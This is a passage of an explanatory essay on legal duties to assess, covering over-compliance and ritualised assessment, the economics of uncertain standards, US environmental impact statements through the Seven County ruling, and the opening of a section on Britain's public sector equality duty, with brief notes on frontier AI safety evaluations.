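# Duties to assess impacts, over-compliance, and mandatory safety evaluations of frontier AI

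## Duties to assess, vague standards and the two ways they go wrong

A duty to assess is a legal obligation to examine and record the likely effects or risks of an activity, usually before it begins. Such duties are common. Federal agencies in the United States must write an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project, British public bodies must have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions, and companies in the European Union must study how a risky use of personal data could affect the people concerned. More recently, the European Union and several American states have placed similar duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models.

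Few of these laws specify how much assessment is enough. A statute may call only for "appropriate" measures or a "reasonable" inquiry, so managers have to guess what a judge or regulator will make of their work years later. Some organisations respond by writing far more than anyone will read, such as the 3,600-page environmental statement for one American railway. This is over-compliance, which means doing more than the law requires or than is useful, in order to be safe from challenge. Others fill in a form after they have made the decision. This is a ritualised assessment, which staff carry out as routine and whose result could not have changed the decision. A single document can have both faults if it is very long and has no effect on the decision.

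### Kinds of duty

A procedural duty requires an organisation to follow a process but leaves it free to make any decision afterwards. For example, a council that must consider how closing a library would affect poorer residents may still close it after careful consideration. A substantive duty limits the decision itself, as when a permit caps the sulphur that a power station may emit. Most duties to assess are procedural, but some laws also require the organisation to reduce any risks it identifies, which makes them partly substantive.

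Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule's content is fixed in advance, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as the duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content when a court applies it to a particular case. "Due regard" and "appropriate" are vague standards, so nobody can be sure what they require until a court or regulator has applied them.

More precise drafting may not remove the problem. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about what the law is from uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about how the law applies to them. Because the last two pervade daily life, Muchmore thinks legal uncertainty is less of a problem than people usually suppose. This argument applies to assessments to some extent. A statute could specify how many chapters an assessment must have and still leave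 a company unsure what its product will do once a million people have it, which is what the assessment is meant to find out.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

Legislators writing the first general AI laws turned to impact assessments almost automatically. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) compared Singapore's model framework, the draft EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. Kaminski found that all three relied on a light-touch form of risk regulation, in which developers look at their data, assess impacts, reduce harms and perhaps disclose some information. Kaminski warned that impact assessments bring "policy baggage" from environmental law and other fields. They work poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, and adopting them means assuming that the technology will go ahead with adjustments.

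The newer laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Several US state laws instead use a threshold of more than 10^26 training operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform to train the model. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, so that the developer or an outside tester can judge whether it could cause serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which risks it tests for, which results trigger action, and what that action is. A system card is a report released with a model that gives its test results and safety measures. The terms "safety case" and "systemic risk" come from older fields of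 regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Systemic risk is the EU's legal term for large-scale harm that may arise from very large online platforms or the most capable AI models.

### The economics of an uncertain standard

The usual economic account of vague law comes from *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) and a formal model that the pair published the following year. Economists had learned from theories of criminal deterrence that people have less reason to obey the law if they may escape punishment. Craswell and Calfee agreed, but they identified a second effect of uncertainty that gives people more reason to comply, and showed that either effect can be larger.

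Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) sets out the model, using the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the level of risk the railway runs. Running more trains or buying fewer spark arresters raises x, which gives the railway a benefit B(x) and imposes an expected loss L(x) on other people. The best level for everyone taken together, x\*, is where a little more risk would gain the railway exactly as much as it costs the neighbours, so B′(x\*) = L′(x\*). If the law permits risk up to x\* and no further, and the railway's managers know this, they choose x\*, because they pay no damages up to that level and beyond it the damages exceed what they would gain.

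Now suppose the managers do not know where the court will draw the line. Write F(x) for the probability that a court finds the railway liable at risk level x. The railway's expected payoff becomes

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and the slope of that payoff at the ideal level x\* is

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

The railway does better by taking too much risk when this expression is positive and too little when it is negative. The part containing 1 − F reflects the chance that the railway will escape liability, leaving its neighbours to bear some of the harm from extra risk without compensation. The part containing F′ reflects the benefit of appearing more careful in court. Each step towards caution lowers the probability that the railway will have to pay damages, and this reduction is worth more when the damages are larger.

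Calfee and Craswell construct a plausible case in which courts err equally in both directions, with the possible standards spread symmetrically around the ideal level, and defendants still over-comply. Whether defendants over-comply depends largely on the penalty for a near miss. If those who barely fail pay only for the harm beyond the permitted level, they never have a reason to over-comply, but if they must pay for all of the harm, they may have a strong one. By the same logic, companies have a reason to pad their assessments if a court will strike down an entire approval because of one thin chapter, but not if a regulator will merely ask them to redo the chapter.

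An example with invented figures shows how the same firm can end up at either extreme. The firm can spend $1m, $2m, $3m or $4m on an assessment. If someone challenges the assessment, the probability that the court finds it inadequate is 60%, 30%, 10% or 4% respectively. Such a finding costs the firm $20m.

| Units of effort | Cost of effort | Chance of failing if challenged | Expected total cost, every assessment challenged | Expected total cost, 15% examined |
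|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1m | 60% | $13m | $2.8m |
| 2 | $2m | 30% | $8m | $2.9m |
| 3 | $3m | 10% | $5m | $3.3m |
| 4 | $4m | 4% | $4.8m | $4.12m |

When every assessment faces a challenge, the firm chooses four units. The fourth costs $1m and cuts the chance of losing $20m by six percentage points, which is worth $1.2m. When a regulator examines only 15% of assessments, the firm chooses one unit, because even the second, which halves the chance of failure, is worth only $0.9m. The two columns differ only in the rate of examination; the legal test is equally vague and the firm equally selfish in both. On these figures, the firm buys two units if the rate is between about 17% and 25%, three if it is between 25% and about 83%, and four above that.

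Suppose that three units is the useful amount, and that the fourth adds only protection. A regulator who can examine just 15% of assessments could get three units by setting the loss anywhere between roughly $33m and $111m. Scaling the $20m up in full proportion, to about $133m, makes the expected loss the same as if every assessment were challenged, and so brings back the wasteful fourth unit. Calfee and Craswell show algebraically that the textbook advice to multiply a penalty by one over the probability of punishment holds only in special cases. Where defendants already have reason to be cautious, the right multiplier is much smaller and may even be less than one.

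Real regulators do not pick their 15% at random. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Baker and Raskolnikov summarise their model and observe that regulators with limited resources may pursue the most egregious violations, which are easier to prove and can bring larger recoveries. The size of a firm's shortfall then matters, but a firm that complies gains nothing from an unassailable position, since its sanction is zero either way. Such enforcement gives firms good reason to avoid being among the worst violators but little reason to excel.

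### Why the effort may go into paper

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm makes one choice, how far to comply. An assessment involves at least two, because the firm can spend money on inquiry (tests, site visits, people who know the subject) or on paperwork (lawyers, appendices, a longer list of rejected alternatives). A judge who reads the finished document sees the paperwork and has to infer the inquiry. If another appendix lowers the chance of losing by as much as another experiment, and costs less, a firm that cares only about the lawsuit will add the appendix. Unlike paperwork, inquiry may also turn up something that stops the project.

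The sociologist Lauren Edelman arrived at a similar worry by studying what American employers did after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, which forbade discrimination without clearly defining it. In a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), she argued that employers have to work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates their procedures, and has weak enforcement mechanisms. A typical duty to assess has all three features. Employers responded to the Act by creating new offices and posts. They tended to copy other employers' arrangements that had survived a lawsuit or never faced one.

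Edelman uses the term symbolic compliance for cases where an organisation adopts the visible forms of compliance, such as documents, offices and procedures, without changing what it does. In 1999 she and two co-authors examined internal grievance procedures that employers set up believing these would shield them from liability, even if they did little to reduce discrimination. Judges sometimes accepted the existence of a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, but in other cases they held the employer liable anyway. In a book extending the argument, Edelman (2016) contends that ambiguous law leads to largely symbolic policies, and that courts then base their understanding of compliance on those policies.

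This challenges the assumption in Calfee and Craswell's economic model that the probability F is set from outside, by the errors of courts. If Edelman is right, regulated organisations help to shape F, because judges come to expect whatever most of those organisations do. A company that spends money on unusual and searching inquiry may then be no safer legally than a competitor with the standard set of documents.

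Auditing offers a parallel. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors who cannot inspect an organisation's work inspect its system for controlling that work instead, and that managers learn to make their organisations auditable. On his account, the audit becomes a ritual that reliably reassures people but only sometimes informs them. Critics asked how such effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers with the model of the audit trail he had set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). In the 2019 paper he also softens his original thesis, arguing that auditing does not inherently subvert the values it is supposed to protect and may enhance them.

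The richest field evidence comes from nursing homes. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) followed inspections in the United States, England and Australia over about two decades. They borrow the idea of ritualism from the sociologist Robert Merton, and define regulatory ritualism as accepting the official means of reaching a goal while losing all focus on the goal. One variety is documentation ritualism, in which a home keeps its documents in order but provides poor care.

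Regulators had insisted that staff at one home in a large American city write goals into each resident's care plan. The staff wrote goals that were too easy to fail. One resident was to keep food out of a purse on three days of the week, and another was to control "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day. Staff had also filled out no medication sheets for a month, and the researchers saw a rat. The inspectors believed that the home probably ought to close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time over a different case and they did not want to go through it again. In the economic model, the regulated firm fears legal challenge, but here that fear had made the regulator timid too.

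In the United States, nearly everyone blamed this on vague standards. Nursing homes complained that broad standards let inspectors be arbitrary, while consumer groups complained that inspectors could not enforce them. Both asked for more specific rules, and legislators readily added them. By the late 1980s, inspectors in most states were supposed to check around a thousand federal and state rules, which was more than they could manage. One Midwestern inspector admitted to using about a tenth of the state rules repeatedly and most of the others never. A Chicago team rated every dietary standard in a home as met because the dietary problems looked so serious that there was no time to examine them properly. When a dietician came back two weeks later, many of the same standards were recorded as not met.

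Australia at that time had 31 broad standards and no mandatory protocols. When different inspectors rated the same Australian home, their total scores agreed almost perfectly, with reliability coefficients between 0.93 and 0.96, while agreement on the far more specific American rules was extremely low. This is evidence against the inference that vague standards lead to ritual and that precision fixes it, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment, since the inspectors also worked in different ways.

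Braithwaite and colleagues add a political explanation for why hollow duties keep appearing. When voters demand action after a scandal, politicians who would rather deregulate are drawn to measures that look tough but force little change. A new rule costs the state almost nothing. Inspectors usually get no extra time to enforce it, so they check the older rules a little less.

Research on AI companies has begun to report similar patterns, but the evidence is still thin. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, warns that AI regulation may produce symbolic documentation if companies lack the capacity to do more, and that committees and review procedures achieve little unless they shape product decisions. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners ranked regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They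 gave high ratings to requirements that served users or developers, such as human oversight and performance monitoring. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management, which they saw as serving mainly auditors and regulators, as low in impact despite the substantial effort involved. These are the opinions of people who have to do the paperwork, and a regulator might reply that a document can matter a good deal to someone outside the company.

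A large number of safety tests can hide gaps in an assessment, just as a large number of pages can. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks, which are standardised tests for models, with the categories of systemic risk in the EU AI Act. A developer could report extensive safety testing based on many questions about bias and false statements, yet leave whole categories of risk unexamined. A single benchmark accounted for 96.4% of the bias questions. The count leaves out tests that developers run privately, so it is weak evidence about any one company, but it shows how such gaps could arise. *Frontier AI Auditing* connects the danger with Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise a measure once it becomes a target, at the expense of what it was meant to capture.

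### The case for duties to assess

The theory of reflexive regulation gives legislators a serious reason to regulate process. Meers traces the theory to the legal theorist Gunther Teubner in *Blame Games in Reflexive Discrimination Law*, a forthcoming article on British equality law. Teubner sees society as many subsystems, such as companies, schools and local government, each with its own norms, which the legal scholar Sandra Fredman compares to languages. People in a company translate a legal command into terms they already use, such as profit and competition, and react to the translation. Orders that dictate an outcome therefore tend to fail, because people ignore them or respond in ways that nobody intended. Reflexive regulators instead require an organisation to follow a process that prompts it to examine its own conduct, and they let it work out a response.

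This theory depends heavily on officials putting their reasoning in writing. An official who must set out the assumptions and uncertainties behind a plan will find a risky plan harder to justify to colleagues, so fewer risky plans should go ahead. Consultation is supposed to help similarly, by bringing in people affected by the decision who would otherwise have had no part in it.

Australian nursing-home inspections provide some evidence that writing reasons can have this effect. At the end of each inspection, the team listed the positives and negatives under each of the 31 standards, knowing that they would have to explain their ratings to the home's managers. Sometimes they found that they didn't have enough information to rate a standard and had to go and get it. American teams gave reasons only for failures, and the team leader ticked the remaining standards as met without discussing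 them. However, until 1990 the Australian teams also had to write a supporting statement for each standard, and their reports often passed 50 typed pages. The government then let them group the standards under seven objectives, which cut reports to about ten pages and made them easier for consumers to use.

Meers argues, against proponents of reflexive regulation, that a form requiring officials to think also gives them a way to deflect blame. The political scientist Christopher Hood uses the term "protocolisation" for the general habit of adopting standard procedures so that, if things go wrong, officials can say they followed the procedure instead of having to defend their own judgement. Consultation can also deflect blame. In an experiment that Meers cites, members of the public were less inclined to blame a council for cutting services for homeless people if it had first held a town hall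 meeting.

Which of these effects is stronger may depend on money and enforcement. Meers surveyed 267 British civil servants, all with experience of equality assessments, about a proposed duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage. Most supported the idea, but many expected a tick-box exercise because they lacked the time and staff to do it well. Meers then randomly gave 432 others one of four versions of the policy. The versions varied in whether the government provided £20 million to support public bodies, and in whether the equality regulator could issue compliance notices or only publish guidance. Both the money and the enforcement powers made civil servants less likely to expect box-ticking and more likely to expect the policy to work.

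The experiment measured an online panel's expectations about a hypothetical policy rather than actual conduct, and no participant had to write an assessment. Still, the finding is consistent with the invented firm above, which did the minimum when a regulator rarely checked. It doesn't resolve the harder half of the problem, which is that the same firm did too much when someone always checked. Stronger enforcement raises effort, but whether the extra effort goes into inquiry depends on what the enforcer can see.

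### Four questions for each case

The theories point to different features of a duty, and one can ask about each of them in any particular law:

- Who judges whether the assessment was adequate? A judge with the document in hand, a regulator with inspectors and an engineer who can rerun the test will reward different kinds of effort. It matters too how often they look.
- What does failure cost? A lost project, a fine and a request to rewrite a chapter pull behaviour in different directions, and the cost of narrowly failing may matter more than the maximum penalty.
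- Can the result change the decision? If the organisation has already committed itself, or if no possible finding would count as a reason to stop, the assessment is a ritual however well its writers do the job.
- Does anyone check the assessment against the world? Neighbours can compare a forecast of noise from a new runway with the noise. Where nobody makes that comparison, a wrong assessment and a right one look the same on the shelf.

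## Environmental impact statements in the United States

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. Stava and Thogmartin (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, count more than 190 states and countries that have followed its example. The Act requires a federal agency to write a "detailed statement", now known as an environmental impact statement, before it takes "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement must describe the foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing) and any resources the project would permanently use up. A private project can come under the Act if it needs federal land, money or approval.

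Most federal actions never reach that threshold. Agencies handle routine actions through a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks, and unclear cases through an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full statement. About 99% of reviews take one of these two forms, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that the Act created. For a full statement, the agency announces that it will prepare one, publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and publishes a final version with its replies. It then waits at least 30 days before recording its decision.

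### How a short text became a demanding duty

The Act left "major", "significantly" and "detailed" undefined, and it did not mention the courts. An earlier Senate version would have required only a "finding" that officials had studied the environmental effects. Senator Edmund Muskie, who distrusted agencies with a single mission, proposed a "detailed statement" instead, with input from outside agencies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Schiff and Yates (2025) consider that change momentous because it later let judges review an agency's work closely while describing the review as procedural. Both are lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law firm, who criticize how NEPA developed.

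The development began in 1971 with *Calvert Cliffs*, a case about how the Atomic Energy Commission considered environmental effects when it approved nuclear plants. Judge Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that agencies had flexibility over the Act's general environmental policy, but that courts would strictly enforce its procedures.

The Supreme Court kept Wright's distinction and used it to narrow the courts' role. In 1976, borrowing a phrase from an earlier appeals court ruling, it said judges should ensure that an agency has taken a "hard look" at the environmental consequences and then leave the choice to the agency. In 1989 it held that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, which makes the duty purely procedural.

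The standard for how hard an agency must look at environmental impacts is vague, and the lower courts gave it most of its content. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in 1976 that they had created a "common law" of NEPA. The Supreme Court rarely intervened. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, a Texas Law Review essay that defends the Act, counts eighteen Supreme Court cases under NEPA. Environmental plaintiffs lost all of them after winning in the court below.

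Meanwhile, lower courts made thousands of decisions, and an agency's chances of winning depended partly on where its opponents sued. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, hears about half of all NEPA cases. Schiff and Yates cite a study finding that plaintiffs there won 42% of their NEPA cases during the Bush administration, compared with 15% in the other circuits combined.

### From a missing page to a longer document

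Under NEPA, no court can order an agency to choose the greener option, so opponents of a project have to argue that the agency left something out. A county or a campaign group can sue on that ground itself, a right that the US frontier AI laws do not give to outsiders. The challenger searches the record for an effect that the agency ignored or an alternative that it dismissed too quickly. If the court agrees with the challenger, it sends the review back, and it may also cancel the approval or forbid work until the review is complete. Once the agency has added the missing analysis, it can approve the same project again.

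The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* follows one project through this cycle. The institute is a think tank that favours faster building, and its study covers more than 1,400 cases. In 2012 the US Forest Service finished its review of the Smokey Project, a plan to reduce wildfire risk by thinning and controlled burning on about 7,000 acres of Californian forest. The service had written an environmental assessment and concluded that the impact would not be significant. A campaign group sued in September 2013, arguing that the service had not done enough to protect the northern spotted owl.

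In February 2017 the court halted the project, holding that the service had failed to take a hard look or to consider enough alternatives. The service supplied more information, the court lifted its order in March 2018, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the service in June 2019. In 2020, before much work had been done, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site. The Breakthrough Institute concedes that nobody can determine how much the delay contributed to the fire. The case is also extreme, since the median project in the study spent one year and seven months in court.

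Even if most lawsuits fail, this shows an official planning the next forest project that leaving out an analysis of the owl may cause years of delay. Adding an unnecessary chapter takes only the time needed to write it. In Calfee and Craswell's model, this kind of large penalty for narrowly missing the standard leads to over-compliance. Agencies address every issue that a challenger might raise, which makes the documents longer, slower to produce and more expensive. Foresters and lawyers call this "defensive NEPA".

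There is less direct evidence that the threat of lawsuits makes statements longer than the popularity of this theory suggests. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) lists possible lawsuits, technical complexity, the needs of several agencies and replies to public comments as things that may affect length, but the council did not measure any of these effects. Its figures also fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. Plaintiffs sue the Forest Service more often than any other agency under NEPA, yet its final statements averaged 486 pages, well below the government-wide mean of 661. An authority setting up a communications network for emergency services produced by far the longest statements, with four that averaged 5,654 pages. Projects differ too much for this to refute the theory, but exposure to lawsuits is clearly not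 the only thing that makes statements long.

### Page limits and deadlines

The council's 1978 regulations set a normal limit of 150 pages for a final statement, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal. Forty years later, few agencies kept to these limits. In June 2023, Congress used the Fiscal Responsibility Act to put similar limits into the National Environmental Policy Act itself: 150 pages for a statement, 300 if the proposal is of "extraordinary complexity", and 75 for an environmental assessment. It also set deadlines of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment.

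*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, compares energy-related statements from before and after the change. It counts every 500 words of main text as a page, so its page counts are not comparable with the council's.

| Final statements | Mean pages | Median pages | Within 150 pages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 2013–2018, including summaries and lists | 661 | 447 | 7% | Council on Environmental Quality |
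| All agencies, 2018, core text only | 489 | not given | 19% | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Energy, before June 2023 | 317 | 260 | not given | Zapatka and Landau |
| Energy, after June 2023 | 269 | 212 | 32% | Zapatka and Landau |

Even after the change, 35% of the energy statements exceeded 300 pages, the limit for the most complex proposals. The change may not have caused the fall in length, as many of the later statements were already under way when Congress acted.

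A larger problem is that the limits do not apply to appendices. Appendices averaged 1,042 pages in the council's 2013–2018 sample, more than the statements themselves. An agency worried about a lawsuit can therefore shorten its main text by moving material into appendices. Zapatka and Landau did not count appendices, so their figures cannot show whether the documents as a whole became shorter.

### Where the time goes

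The council measures preparation time from the agency's first notice to the final statement. The median was 3.2 years for statements finished between 2010 and 2018. It was 3.6 years in 2019 and had fallen to 2.2 years by 2024, when 41% of statements took two years or less. Fifteen of the 1,903 statements in the data took between 13 and 14 years. Most of the recent drop came before the 2023 deadlines could have had much effect, and all of it came before the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies.

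All of this time passes before anyone can sue over the final decision. Fear of a lawsuit may account for some of it, but the council also mentions project changes, funding, community concerns, and pauses by applicants or Congress. Agencies rarely recorded when or why they had stopped work, so nobody can divide the total among these causes. After issuing the final statement, agencies took a median of 2.8 months to record a decision, although the rules required them to wait only 30 days. Zapatka and Landau also attribute slow projects to staff shortages, financing and supply chains. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, reviewed the research and concluded that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay.

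Litigation can continue for years after approval. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, the first challenge typically came less than six months after final approval, and 7% of projects remained in litigation for more than six years. For energy projects, the median time from approval to the last court ruling was three years. These figures measure how long lawsuits lasted, which can differ from how long projects were delayed. Work can legally continue during a lawsuit unless a court stops it, although a developer may hesitate to spend heavily on a project whose approval a judge could cancel.

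Few reviews lead to a lawsuit. The council's data imply about 127 full statements a year, and if those are 1% of reviews, agencies complete about 12,700 reviews annually. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found about 39 appeals a year between 2013 and 2022, or about one for every 325 reviews. Including lower-court cases would raise the share of reviews challenged in court.

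The risk of a lawsuit is much greater for full statements. They account for 42% of the appeal rulings in the institute's larger study, which works out to roughly one ruling for every eight statements. This estimate is crude, because the datasets cover different years and a single statement can produce several rulings. It still shows how critics and defenders can both be right about how often lawsuits happen, because critics usually have big projects in mind while defenders count every review.

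Agencies usually win in court. They won about 80% of the 2013–2022 appeals, and in the larger study only 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise or redo its analysis. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) says the larger study discloses more of its limitations than the institute's first study did, but objects that its sweeping conclusions ignore them. An earlier Legal Planet post criticised the institute for looking only at appeals, which are the second stage of litigation. The high win rate doesn't show whether agencies write too much, because they may win as a result of writing so much.

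### The Utah railway

In early 2020 a group of seven Utah counties applied to build an 88-mile railway from the Uinta Basin to the national network. Oil producers in the basin had to move their crude by truck over mountain roads. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, published a draft statement, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, published in August 2021, was more than 3,600 pages long, with roughly 600 pages of main text and almost 3,000 of appendices and replies to comments. The board approved the line that December.

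Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit rejected many of their claims but cancelled the approval, partly because it agreed that the board's 3,600-page impact statement had said too little about the consequences of the oil traffic. A railway built to carry oil would lead to more drilling in the basin (an "upstream" effect), and refineries on the Gulf Coast would process the oil and pollute the air (a "downstream" effect). The board had estimated the number of new wells and discussed emissions from refining, but went no further because it did not know which refineries would receive the oil and had no power over drilling or refining.

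The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight participating justices agreed on the result; Justice Neil Gorsuch had withdrawn from the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" in NEPA cases. He reasoned that because NEPA is procedural and puts no limits on the final decision, a judge should ask only whether the agency's conduct was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

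Kavanaugh distinguished the case from a ruling a year earlier, in which the Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. He reasoned that the meaning of "detailed" may be a question of law, but how much detail the impact statement for a particular railway needs is a factual judgement, often a prediction, for the agency to make. He wrote that courts should accept the agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a short explanation can be detailed enough, and pointed to the page limits Congress had set in 2023.

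Kavanaugh also gave a practical reason, which closely matches the defensive-drafting theory. According to Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, he wrote that strict courts had caused "litigation-averse agencies to take ever more time" and to write ever longer statements. He believed this led to fewer and more expensive projects.

Kavanaugh held that the board had to study the railway but could leave out separate projects that the railway might encourage, even foreseeable ones. This was especially clear because the board did not regulate oil drilling or refining. Under his opinion, a defect in an impact statement no longer automatically justifies cancelling an approval. The challenger must give the court reason to think that the agency might have decided differently if it had included the missing material.

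Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. By law, the board could not refuse a railway because of what other people might do with its cargo, so NEPA did not require it to study harms it had no power to act on. She criticised the majority for resting its analysis largely on policy. Under her approach, the contents of a statement depend on the decision the agency has to make, so an agency that could refuse a project because of a distant harm would find it harder to leave that harm out.

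The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) therefore prefers her reasoning and predicts that the majority's opinion will add confusion. According to the Texas Law Review essay, one source of confusion is that Kavanaugh did not make clear whether upstream and downstream effects always fall outside NEPA, or whether courts should merely defer when an agency leaves them out.

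### After the judgment

Lower courts quickly followed the judgment. When the Sierra Club argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had studied a pipeline's downstream emissions badly, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the agency, writing, "Could FERC have taken a different approach? Perhaps" (quoted in Global ELR, 2026). In another pipeline case, the same court declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". The American College of Environmental Lawyers notes that the Ninth Circuit, long the stricter court, has also refused to read the judgment narrowly.

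The results in court are harder to interpret. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by a law firm that advises developers, reports that agencies won more than 80% of the dozens of decisions it reviews, which is about the same as their earlier success rate on appeal. NAEP, the professional association for people who write these reviews, counted only appeal rulings. It found 32 in 2025, up from 26 the year before, and the government prevailed in 72% of the 32. Some of the 2025 rulings came before the *Seven County* judgment. Win rates also depend on which cases people bring, and Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) quotes environmentalists who say they have become "more cautious" about suing. If they drop their weaker cases, the agencies' win rate could stay the same even though the law has become much more favorable to agencies.

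Agencies can still lose in court. WilmerHale describes a ruling against the Forest Service in Washington State, where the maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on properly. In Alaska, the service had built projected growth into its definition of a project's purpose, so that only one outcome could satisfy it. By ruling against the service, the court there enforced something close to a ban on ritualised assessment.

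When agencies lose in court, judges now more often leave the approval in place while the agency corrects its analysis. WilmerHale points out that developers who have already begun construction have a stronger argument against cancelling the approval. This reduces the penalty for an assessment that falls slightly short, but it rewards developers for building before a court has decided whether the assessment was adequate.

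The executive branch has loosened the duty at the same time. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2024 that the Council on Environmental Quality had never had the power to issue its government-wide regulations, and the council rescinded them in April 2025 after an order from President Trump. Sixteen agencies then adopted their own procedures, which took effect immediately, and allowed 30 days for comment. Environmental groups, in a joint submission published by Earthjustice, took this as a sign that the agencies had little interest in public opinion.

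The Interior Department now accepts reviews written by the companies applying for permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would write the Supreme Court's deference to agencies into the statute. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed page limits for its own statements, justifying them with the 661-page average from 2013–2018.

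### Critics and defenders

Both sides accept that judges developed NEPA into what it is known for today. Kavanaugh wrote that "a 1970 legislative acorn has grown over the years into a judicial oak", and the Texas Law Review essay likewise describes how the courts built a strict set of requirements on a vague text. The two sides disagree about whether those requirements were worth having.

Schiff and Yates argue that NEPA put a straitjacket on the American economy. They cite a D.C. Circuit judge who confidently blamed environmental litigation for falling productivity growth in construction since 1970. The evidence for this broad claim is weak. Many other things have changed in construction since 1970, and the Texas Law Review essay notes that Kavanaugh cited no authority for his own account of the economic damage. The critics have a stronger case about individual projects. Full impact statements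 are long and often challenged in court, and a lost case can delay a project for years while the agency writes an analysis that leads to the same decision.

Defenders reply that the duty changes decisions even though it cannot dictate them. The essay argues that officials may be reluctant to look for bad news, but that they regularly adopt measures to reduce the harm once the law has made them find it. The best evidence for this comes from Stava and Thogmartin, who examined 108 statements and found that agencies had changed the alternatives under consideration in 78, crediting public comments in 69 of those. Agencies changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 statements and replaced their preferred option in 21 of the 104 where this could be checked.

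These numbers suggest that impact statements are more than a formality. However, they are based on agencies' own explanations of why they made changes, and agencies have reason to appear responsive. A changed alternative is also not necessarily less harmful, and some changes might have happened without NEPA.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than Kavanaugh's. Strict judicial review probably made large statements longer and badly delayed some projects, but lawsuits over federal decisions remained unusual, and the process that courts enforced changed many plans. Deference should reduce padding, but it may also lead agencies to investigate less, because an agency that expects to win in court whatever it leaves out has less reason to look for effects it would rather not find.

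It is too early to tell which reduction will be larger, because most of the reviews that courts have judged so far predate the new procedures. Repeating Stava and Thogmartin's count on newer statements would help, since a fall in the number of altered plans would be a better warning than any change in length or win rates. None of these studies compares the harm agencies forecast with the harm that followed, so they cannot show whether the longer statements were more accurate than the shorter ones.

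## The equality duty on public bodies in Britain

A British public body must consider equality whenever it exercises one of its functions, whether reforming a benefit or buying office equipment, whereas an American agency has to write a full environmental statement only for a major project. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, harassment and victimisation, to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not, and to foster good relations between them. The relevant characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation.

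This public sector equality duty took effect on 5 April 2011. The UK Government's *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), a guide for officials who must comply, explains that the duty binds almost 200 listed authorities and categories of authority, including councils, police forces and state schools. It also binds private companies while they carry out public functions, such as admitting someone to a privately run prison.

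Parliament created an earlier version of the duty, covering only race, in 2000, after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager in London, found institutional racism in the police. Until then, discrimination law had focused on people who were proven to have broken it. The new duty required authorities to examine their own practices without waiting for a complaint. Similar duties for disability and sex followed, and the 2010 Act merged all three and added the other characteristics.

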